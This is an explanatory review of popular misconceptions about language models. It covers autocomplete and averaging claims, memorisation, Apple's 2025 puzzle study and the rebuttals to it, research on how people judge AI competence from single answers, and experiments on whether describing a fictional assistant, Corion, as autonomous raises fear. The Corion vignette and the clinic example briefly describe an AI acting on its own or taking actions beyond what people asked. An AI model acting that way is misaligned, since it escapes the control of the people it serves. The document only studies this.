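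Lin's best examples of novelty come from systems that pair a language model with a way to check its suggestions. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Lin agrees that the novelty doesn't come from the model alone, and a defender of the slogan could credit the search and say the model only supplied guesses. Still, a system built around a next-token predictor produced something new, and AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

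Even if all the earlier steps in the argument were true, it would not follow that language models are harmless, because a machine can do harm without doing anything new. Mistranslating "good morning" took no originality. Neither does reciting someone's private details from the training text, another risk in the parrots paper, or deleting a folder with a standard command.

The effects of a model's output depend on the software around it. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetic databases without changing the model itself. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The columnist at The Argument asked Anthropic's Claude, in a terminal window, to find and install a suitable model. Claude's output was a series of predicted tokens, and through it Claude installed GPT-2 on the laptop in less than five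 minutes. Ben, in the clinic, overlooked the possibility that a model's predictions could lead to actions like this.

The same theory can alarm one person and reassure another. Bender and colleagues thought that models had no access to meaning, and that this made them dangerous once people started reading their output. The columnist complains that others use the same idea to dismiss warnings that AI might act against human interests. The theory's effect presumably depends on what people already feared. Hearing that a machine has no intentions will reassure someone who fears that it does, but not someone who fears plausible nonsense in a medical record. Neither Lin nor the columnist measured how readers react.

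### Averages, copies and minds

Lin's taxonomy covers more than autocomplete, using four distinctions to sort out six misconceptions. One is between how developers pretrain a model and how the deployed system behaves. Another is between the probabilities a model has learned and the text that software draws from them. A third separates the places where information can be stored (the weights, the current input and separate storage). The last is between competence at a task and agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. Each misconception contains some truth but blurs at least one of these distinctions.

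| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Developers pretrain it to predict the next token | Later training, tools and the rest of the deployed system |
| It produces the average of the internet | It learns which continuations are common | Prompts and settings can bring out uncommon ones |
| It just memorizes its training text | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
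| It remembers everything about its users, or nothing | Ordinary use leaves the weights alone | The product may store notes and reinsert them later |
| Its safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same weights that hold the model's skills |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without being human-like | Doing a task well doesn't prove a mind, and lacking a human mind doesn't prove incompetence |

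A language model has no single distribution with a single centre, because its probabilities change with each input. This contradicts the averaging theory, which Larson (2026) states in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* as "All models converge on the center of the distribution." Suppose the probabilities for three possible next words are 60%, 30% and 10%. Software that always picks the most likely word will never write the other two, while software that samples will write the least likely word one time in ten. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes these odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The three words have probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2% at *T* = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at *T* = 2.

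Lin concludes that bland output usually comes from product choices, such as a low temperature, cautious instructions and training that favours generic phrasing. This is mathematically sound, but Lin also cites research in which stories that people wrote with a model's help were individually more creative and more similar to one another. In a dataset of over four million artworks, average novelty fell among artists who adopted AI, though the most novel content became more novel among those who explored widely. Lin also insists, in discussing safety filters, that training on human preferences changes the weights, so a user who raises the temperature may not recover what the training removed. People who expect a chatbot to be bland by default will therefore often be right, even if they are wrong about the cause.

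The memorizing theory, which holds that a model's answers are copies, conflicts with Chiang's blurry JPEG analogy, which implies that a model cannot produce exact copies. Chiang wrote that a search for a quotation would never find a match. Both claims are too strong. Bender and colleagues cite a method for extracting personal information from a language model, which worked better on larger models than on smaller ones. Most output, according to Lin, is still recombination. Researchers can check whether a particular passage is a copy by comparing it with the training text.

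The two mistakes create different risks. People who assume that everything a model writes is copied will look for plagiarism and may overlook an invented fact. A hospital that assumes nothing is copied might train a model on patient records, wrongly expecting compression to obscure the names.

Chiang's own condition for dropping the JPEG comparison has also been partly met. AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad-level geometry problems, learned from synthetic data because human examples were scarce, though a program that follows the rules of geometry generated the data, not a chatbot. People still use the comparison. *AI as a Fuzzy Library* (Cecil, 2026) makes a similar one and objects to phrases such as "Claude says that", which may suggest more reasoning and trustworthiness than a model has.

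Lin argues that people who hold anthropomorphic theories infer beliefs and feelings from fluent, first-person text, even though developers trained the model to write that way. People who hold deflationary theories conclude from the training objective that the model is incompetent. In Lin's view, both groups mistakenly treat competence and agency as the same thing.

Lin is less careful about what models lack. The article states flatly that they have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness, but its conclusion says the framework does not settle whether they understand, reason or have agency. The conclusion's position is easier to defend. Lin supports the stronger claim by arguing that models have no body, do not keep learning during use and have no stable internal state. But philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires a body. As for learning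 and stability, a product that keeps notes between conversations does carry something over. By Lin's own distinction between a model and a deployed system, the system may have a kind of memory that the model lacks.

### The case for deflation

The strongest current defence of the deflationary view comes from Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose book *The AI Con* appeared in 2025. Part of their case is about hype. TWiT's *AI Con Emily Bender and Alex Hanna Challenge Tech's Hype Machine* reports that they object to the term "AI" because it makes a collection of different methods look like one thing. They accept some uses of machine learning that are well scoped, well tested and trained on suitable data, but reject what they call "synthetic text extruding machines". This is good advice for anyone buying software, since a hospital is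 harder to fool if it asks what a program does and how often it is right instead of whether to adopt AI.

They also want people to attend to harms that are happening now. In Tech Policy Press' *Taking on the AI Con*, Hanna says that the public has responded well to their arguments about labour, the information ecosystem and the environment, but that the effort to educate policymakers has gone badly. Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025) summarizes their conclusion that these harms justify firmly opposing wide adoption and that users should be willing to practise "strategic refusal".

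The parrots paper proposed testing whether a text generator has anything like communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. If people think of a chatbot as a speaker, they may blame the chatbot and forget the company. Bender gives a related answer to Altman's tweet in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. She says people do reuse one another's phrases, but they do it to communicate and because the phrases mean something to them.

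Much of this case would stand even if the deflationary theory were false. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the model in it understands anything. The worry about jobs doesn't need the theory either. The website of The AI Con lists an excerpt titled "Government officials are letting AI do their jobs. Badly." If models did those jobs well, the officials would have more reason to fear losing them. So refuting the slogan doesn't answer Bender and Hanna's concerns about energy and work, which people can share without accepting it.

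The theory does matter to their advice against asking models questions. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this is false. Lin cites a test on the scientific literature in which PaperQA2, an agent that retrieves and reads papers, reached 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had the whole internet and up to a week for each set of questions.

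Perhaps Bender means that next-token prediction doesn't aim at truth, so true answers are a by-product. That fairly describes pretraining, but developers then try to make true answers more likely by training the model to prefer accurate ones and connecting it to search tools. The better reason for caution is that the remaining errors look just like correct answers, which was Chiang's point about the photocopier.

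Bender has made a similar inference about programming. In the 2024 interview, one of the editors read out advice that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had given students, which was to have a language model clone TikTok and take its users and music. Bender said that this showed complete ignorance of how language models work and that one cannot instruct a model to do it. She was surely right that a model couldn't take the users. But one can't infer whether a model can write a working app from the fact that it predicts tokens; one has to try it. By 2026, the columnist at The Argument was having Claude rewrite parts of a commercial video game and fix a crash from a screenshot of the error message.

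### Publishers' rules

Academic publishers have had to turn ideas about language models into instructions for authors. Lin reviewed the AI policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) as of 1 April 2026. Lin approves of their main requirements, that authors disclose AI use, verify citations and protect confidential material, but finds folk theories in the reasons these organizations give.

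The clearest case is the statement in both the SAGE and APS policies that the technology is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin points out that this puts a strong claim about minds in a rule about manuscripts. An editor needs to know whether a model can reliably do a particular task, such as summarizing a literature, and who checked the result. The claim may also go out of date, unlike a duty to check. The same objection applies to Lin's own unqualified statements about what models lack, though they appear in an essay rather than a rule.

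SAGE and the APS also warn that a model may reproduce substantial text from existing sources. This can happen, but Lin thinks the warning encourages people to think of a model as a look-up table and distracts them from a more common failure, in which the model gives an author the structure of someone else's argument in new words. Software that compares wording won't detect this, and an author who thinks of plagiarism as copied sentences will see no need for a citation.

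Some of Lin's other readings are too harsh. The APS warns that models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin takes this to set language against science, as if a system that works with words could not be part of one that verifies facts. But the APS says only that models can produce such content, and an invented reference is an example. The APA tells authors that the organisation running an AI system will likely have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this ignores how differently products store data. An author who runs a model on her own computer, for instance, shares nothing with its developer. But the APA's assumption is the safe one for an author about to paste a confidential manuscript into an ordinary chatbot.

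Journals' AI policies seem to have had little effect. Lin cites a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by He and Bu, who found that roughly 70% of journals had adopted such policies, most of which required authors to disclose AI use. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, and few authors disclosed it. He and Bu detected no difference between journals with and without a policy in how much AI-assisted writing they published.

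This doesn't show that the folk theories are to blame. A disclosure requirement permits AI-assisted writing, so it probably wouldn't reduce the amount much. Journals with more AI-assisted submissions may also have adopted a policy sooner, which would hide a modest reduction. The rarity of disclosure is stronger evidence that the policies are failing, but authors may not disclose for reasons unrelated to how a journal describes language models, such as fear that reviewers will think less of the paper. To find out whether the wording matters, a publisher would have to give different authors different instructions and compare what they disclose.

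## "It cannot reason" and the 2025 Apple puzzle study

Someone can stop thinking of a chatbot as "just autocomplete" and still believe that it cannot reason, however well it writes. Many readers took a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025 as experimental proof of this belief. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

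### Puzzles that get steadily harder

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics tests because the questions may have been in a model's training data. They instead used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, and wrote programs to check every move in an answer.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest of *n* discs, the player first has to move the other *n* − 1 out of the way, then move them back on top of it afterwards. So each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, and *n* discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

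In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

The study mainly compared models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that answer directly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs.

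Two other results seemed more damaging than the collapse itself. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. When the prompt included the full method for solving the puzzle and the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same size.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and small slips

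The first replies came within days. One was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen says the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen objected that long solutions don't fit into an answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens, and the models could produce at most 64,000, which is enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs from their paper.

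That doesn't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits this and suggests that the models stop early by choice, citing an answer in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". This would explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

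Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair point about exams, but a test of what a deployed system might do should let the system use the tools it will have.

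The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study counted the models' failures on those versions. The revised paper keeps only the smaller versions. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on solvable versions with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had little trouble with three pairs, and with a boat that held four it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. The length of a solution is a poor guide to how much thought it needs. The 100-pair solution takes 197 crossings, but one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, which never leaves an actor without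 their own agent. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three, because very few sequences of moves solve them.

But a longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If the model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a solution of *m* moves right with probability *p*ᵐ.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | No mistakes, if 1 move in 100 goes wrong | No mistakes, if 1 move in 1,000 goes wrong |
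|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will seem to collapse at around eight discs, even though the model itself hasn't changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the collapse as small errors adding up. Apple's figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this explanation quite well. It solved eight discs 18.2% of the time, which implies an error in about 0.67% of moves. At that rate, it should solve nine discs only 3.3% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues report its collapse at nine discs.

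"The Illusion of Thinking" rejects one version of the explanation that small errors at a constant rate added up. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when its temperature was set to zero, so that it always wrote the most likely token. This rules out the random choice of tokens as the cause, but not a fixed error rate, because the most likely token can also be wrong. Better evidence against a fixed rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. Errors evidently became more frequent as the puzzle grew.

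Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight discs, and they conclude that the failures come partly from limits of cognition. Their experiment shows that the length of the answer isn't the whole explanation, but the failures could still come from accumulated slips, because a wrong move in one batch spoils all the later batches.

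In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative experiment, which corrected slips as they happened. They gave each move to a fresh call of a language model and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each call is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes produces the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With *p* at 99% and a lead of four, the chance of solving the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, is about 99%. Their system solved it without a mistake, using fairly small models that don't write out long reasoning.

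The designers decided in advance what counts as one step, so the result doesn't show that a model could have organized the job itself. But the same kind of model on its own fails with 10 discs and succeeds with 20 inside a system that checks its moves, so whether "it" can do the puzzle depends on whether "it" means the model or the deployed system.

Newer models can solve harder puzzles, but they still have limits. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at restacking blocks, another of Apple's four puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of puzzles and models as recent as GPT-5 Pro, still reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution becomes too long for a model to track.

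### What the public heard

Most people who heard about the study did not see its puzzles. Molloy (2025), in *‘Complete collapse’*, called it a bombshell and told readers that it "indicates your job is probably safe – for now". RCR Wireless' headline, *Work-shy AI collapses under questioning*, continued "Apple debunks AGI myth". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do.) Kids News' *Alarm bells sound as report shows just how inaccurate AI currently is* warned children who hoped AI would do their homework to reconsider, but homework is more like the small and medium puzzles, which the models could solve.

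Commentators who knew the field drew large conclusions too. In CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating", while noting a weakness in its argument. In The Guardian (2025), he concluded that "we can never fully trust generative AI" and that language models are not a direct route to an AGI that would transform society for the good. He still expected them to be useful for coding, brainstorming and writing, with people checking the results. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, some critics took the study as final evidence that the models were "mere stochastic parrots". The programmer Simon Willison was calmer in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), where he said the study looked like a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings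 in language models.

Apple's researchers didn't write about jobs, and they said in their limitations section that the puzzles covered a narrow slice of reasoning. But they chose the title *The Illusion of Thinking*, and the summary on Apple's web page for the paper refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", while the revised paper has only "questions about their reasoning capabilities".

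Like "just autocomplete", "it cannot reason" can reassure a reader who concludes "my job is safe" and alarm one who concludes "never trust the output". Both conclusions also depend on what a job or a deployment requires, which the puzzles don't show. For example, judging whether an accountant's job is safe requires knowing how well a system does accounts.

### Three meanings of "cannot reason"

People who say that a model cannot reason may mean that it fails at certain tasks. This was true of the models Apple tested, and models will probably continue to fail at some tasks for a long time. But the claim has to specify the task, the model and the date, and it doesn't cover tasks that nobody has tried. In conversation, people tend to extend it to every problem that takes a long chain of original thought.

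The broader claim is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof uses a completely new construction. The proof also has a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones.

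On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space, other than zero alone, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that researchers at the company confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

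No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, since nobody had written them. They refute the claim that language models and the systems built on them can't carry out long, original reasoning. They don't refute the smaller claim, because a system that can prove a theorem may still lose its place in a list of 1,023 moves. They also don't show that a free chatbot could do the same.

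Others who say that a model cannot reason mean that it reaches its answers differently from how we do. The proofs leave this open, because a proof checker would accept valid steps however the model had found them. There is some evidence for a difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. In *Analysis of Optimality*, Gemini's written working for the blocks puzzle goes through the blocks in order, much as a careful person would. The model did worse when the researchers presented the problem in an unfamiliar form, as a graph, though a person might have the same trouble.

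A different route would make a model's mistakes harder to foresee for anyone who goes by what people find difficult.

The remaining meaning of "it cannot reason" is that a model lacks understanding, no matter what it can do. Shojaee and colleagues appeal to this idea when they cite the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. The room's answers are supposed to be perfect, so better answers from a model can't refute the claim, and neither can the proofs. Failures are only weak evidence for it, because people who understand a method such as long multiplication still make mistakes when they use it.

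Whether models understand anything may stay unsettled while their abilities change from month to month, and whether they could take a job or harm somebody depends mostly on their abilities. A person might say "it cannot reason" in the sense of the Chinese room argument, meaning that a model doesn't understand, and then, without noticing, take it to mean that the model can't do hard things, which is a different claim.

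### One answer and what people expect next

People usually judge what else a chatbot can do from what they have seen it get right or wrong, rather than from studies of puzzles. To measure how people make these inferences, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 kinds of test that ranged from law to arithmetic.

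For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether it could answer the other, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where the answer would. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colours did little to change people's estimate of whether the model being judged could do complex chemistry, while a wrong answer was much more likely to change it.

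Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to test which of eight language models people could judge best. GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, if people use a model whenever they think it more likely than not to be right. When they use it only if they are at least 99% sure, mistakes count far more, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

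The reversal is small. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 at the same threshold. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong, and the two scores correspond to average confidence of roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. Both scores also come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's imitation of human judgment, not from people's actual decisions to use a model. It is safer to conclude that people were badly overconfident about the wrong answers of all eight models, and that GPT-4's greater ability did not prevent this.

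In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) think that one wrong answer matters so much because people judge an AI as they would judge a person. Someone who can't do easy sums is unlikely to be good at hard ones, so failing an easy task strongly suggests that a person lacks ability, and succeeding at a hard one strongly suggests that they have it. Dreyfuss and Raux call applying this reasoning to machines *human projection*.

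They tested the theory with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, against 67% for people recruited online, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's performance, and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected fewer right answers on the problems that people find hard, though the expected decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT. In *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism*, an episode of the podcast Colloquy, Raux explains that people therefore overestimate AI on easier problems and underestimate it on harder ones. As the theory predicts, participants also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

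A second experiment examined how people act on such beliefs. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The 117 participants made 60 choices between people and the AI, seeing after each one whether their pick had succeeded, and then decided who should do 10 more problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give the best average result, 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people.

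The researchers gave the AI a name for some participants and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, while for others they presented it as a black box. In the first group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% found the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. The human touches made people more inclined to treat ability as a single thing that the AI either had or lacked. The anthropomorphic presentation therefore did harm without requiring anyone to believe that the AI had feelings.

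Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a study outside the laboratory, using a chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions. Dewey is usually helpful but sometimes answers the wrong question. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes, all of them useless but some more understandable than others. In the researchers' illustration, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reasonable mistake is to explain where in the car to install one, and an odder mistake is to say which baby food is best. Parents who saw the odder kind lost much more trust in the chatbot. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind. They were also less likely to actually use it (1.3% compared with 3.3%), but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 parents.

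From a safety standpoint, the parents' reaction may have been backwards. Anyone shopping for a car seat would notice if they were offered baby food, but people are more likely to miss a mistake that is close to what they asked about.

### A silly mistake and an impressive answer

This can affect decisions. Suppose a law firm's staff calculate 99% of filing deadlines correctly and find half of the contradictions between clauses in long leases. The firm is trying out a language model that gets 95% of deadlines right and finds 80% of the contradictions.

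Carla, who runs one office, sees the model get a deadline wrong because it has given February 30 days. She thinks nobody who makes such a mistake could be trusted with a lease, so she doesn't use the model on leases. If 100 leases a year contain a contradiction, her office misses 50, when it could have missed only 20 with the model.

Her reasoning would be good if the model were a trainee. Suppose she starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be good or bad at leases. Trainees who are good at leases get a date wrong 1% of the time, and those who are bad at them 20% of the time. After one wrong date, the odds are 20 to 1, or about 95%, that a trainee is bad at leases. But if models that are good at leases get dates wrong as often as models that are bad at them, the odds are still even after the mistake.

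David, who runs another office, first sees the model find a contradiction that two partners had missed. He decides that dates must be easy for it and lets it enter 1,000 deadlines a year with nobody checking. It gets 50 of them wrong, when his staff would have got 10 wrong. Like Carla, he assumed that anyone who can do the hard thing can do the easy thing, but he started from a different observation.

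The firm would do best to give the leases to the model and the deadlines to the staff, and it could learn this by testing the model on a few hundred old cases of each kind. The firm is less likely to correct Carla than David, because a wrong deadline leads to an angry client and an inquiry, while a missed contradiction goes unnoticed and her decision looks like caution. Her kind of inference can also make people underestimate a danger. Someone who has seen a model get the length of February wrong may feel sure that it couldn't help a criminal break into a computer network, but that mistake is no better evidence about hacking than it was about leases.

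In his Guardian article, Marcus warned that success with four discs may seduce people into thinking that a model has a general solution, which is David's error. The headline about safe jobs contains Carla's error.

### Researchers disagree too

Specialists disagree about whether language models reason or understand, so a member of the public who is unsure hasn't simply failed to listen to them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers who had recently published on language processing, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They split almost evenly on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The statement was about what such a model might one day do, so respondents could agree with it without thinking that any existing model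 understood anything. The respondents made up about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and most worked in the United States.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, most of them academics. The survey received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. When asked which qualities these systems lacked, 59% selected reasoning, which the survey defined as logical inference. The 16% of respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed.

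The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether opinion has shifted. Both also came before the proofs of 2026, and some respondents would presumably answer differently now. The other 41% in the second survey didn't necessarily think the systems could reason. Only 53% ticked embodiment, or being situated in a physical environment, as something the systems lacked, and it is unlikely that the other 47% thought ChatGPT had a body.

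## "It has no goals" and experiments on described autonomy

Somebody who accepts that AI can prove theorems may still think it harmless because it doesn't want anything. Ben, in the clinic example, reasoned this way when he expected a chatbot connected to the booking system to do only what people asked. The theory that AI has no goals is deflationary, like "just autocomplete", but it concerns what a system will do, not how capable it is.

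On average, Americans credit AI systems with little ability to pursue goals. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people rate AI systems, animals and objects on self-control and the ability to plan and work towards goals. All 14 AI systems scored above inanimate objects, but the highest, Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored only about as high as a chicken. Although Cicero led the AI systems on these abilities, it scored fairly low on moral responsibility, while a self-driving Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee, perhaps because people were thinking of the damage a car can do.

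### The assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues tested whether people fear AI more if they think it has goals of its own. They invented Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. They varied whether people read that Corion had autonomy (the capacity to set its own goals and act on its own) and whether they read that it had sentience (the capacity to sense and feel).

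Across three pilot studies, 374 participants defined "autonomy" and "sentience", ranked the capacities that go with each, and tried out draft descriptions for the main experiments. They associated autonomy with free will, independence and changing one's goals. They associated sentience mainly with emotions, pain and pleasure, but also with free will, so the two ideas overlapped even before the main experiments.

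In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently of others. When a cool breeze enters the room, it switches itself on, stops its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, Corion is off when the breeze comes and stays off until somebody starts it for a new calculation. The sentient Corion takes intense pleasure in the breeze, and the non-sentient one feels nothing. All participants then read the same story about Corion's working day, in which it is blamed for a mistake and has to work overtime while its colleagues stop.

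Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with statements about AI in general. Three of these statements measured perceived harm, including one that AI may harm future generations. Three measured support for bans, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. Others concerned how people should treat AI.

### How much the descriptions changed

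In Experiment 1, 254 people read about autonomy only. Those who read that Corion could not act on its own rated its autonomy 12 out of 100 on average, and those who read that it could rated it 75. The two groups differed much less in their fear of AI. The second group's average for perceived harm was about half a point higher on the seven-point scale.

Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Here the spread was about 1.7 points, so *d* was 0.28. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about an autonomous Corion would be more fearful about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. For the ratings of Corion's autonomy, *d* was 3.20, so that person would give the higher rating about 99% of the time.

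Describing Corion as autonomous did not clearly raise support for bans (*d* = 0.12, a difference that could easily be chance). The description had a larger effect on moral concern than on fear. People who read it were more inclined to say that AI deserves respectful treatment (*d* = 0.44).

In Experiment 2, 256 different people read descriptions that covered only sentience. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by 0.32 and support for bans by 0.30, so sentience at first seemed at least as frightening as autonomy. But people who read about a sentient Corion also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, although the description mentioned only senses, feelings and moods, so they may have feared the autonomy they inferred.

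Experiments 3 and 4 dealt with this by telling everyone about both capacities, in all four combinations. Experiment 4 had about twice as many people and dropped the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case people already understood them differently. In the table, the values of *d* for these two experiments are calculated from the published test statistics, and "none" means no effect distinguishable from chance.

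| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | none | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | none | none | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | none | none | none |

Describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in every experiment, but describing it as sentient did not always do so. Pauketat and colleagues favour the explanation that sentience raised perceived harm only when the description left people free to imagine that a machine with feelings also acts on its own. Another possible explanation they mention is that Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI. The effect of autonomy was smallest in the largest experiment. If one person who had read about autonomy were paired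 at random with one who had not, the first would be the more fearful only 53% of the time.

When the researchers pooled all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 compared with 0.70). This average covers seven outcomes, including how much of a mind people saw in Corion, so it does not show which capacity makes AI seem more threatening. For perceived harm alone, weighting each experiment by its size gives about 0.16 for autonomy and at most 0.08 for sentience, each with a margin of error of about ±0.08. Autonomy therefore made AI seem more threatening, but it is less certain that its effect was larger than that of sentience.

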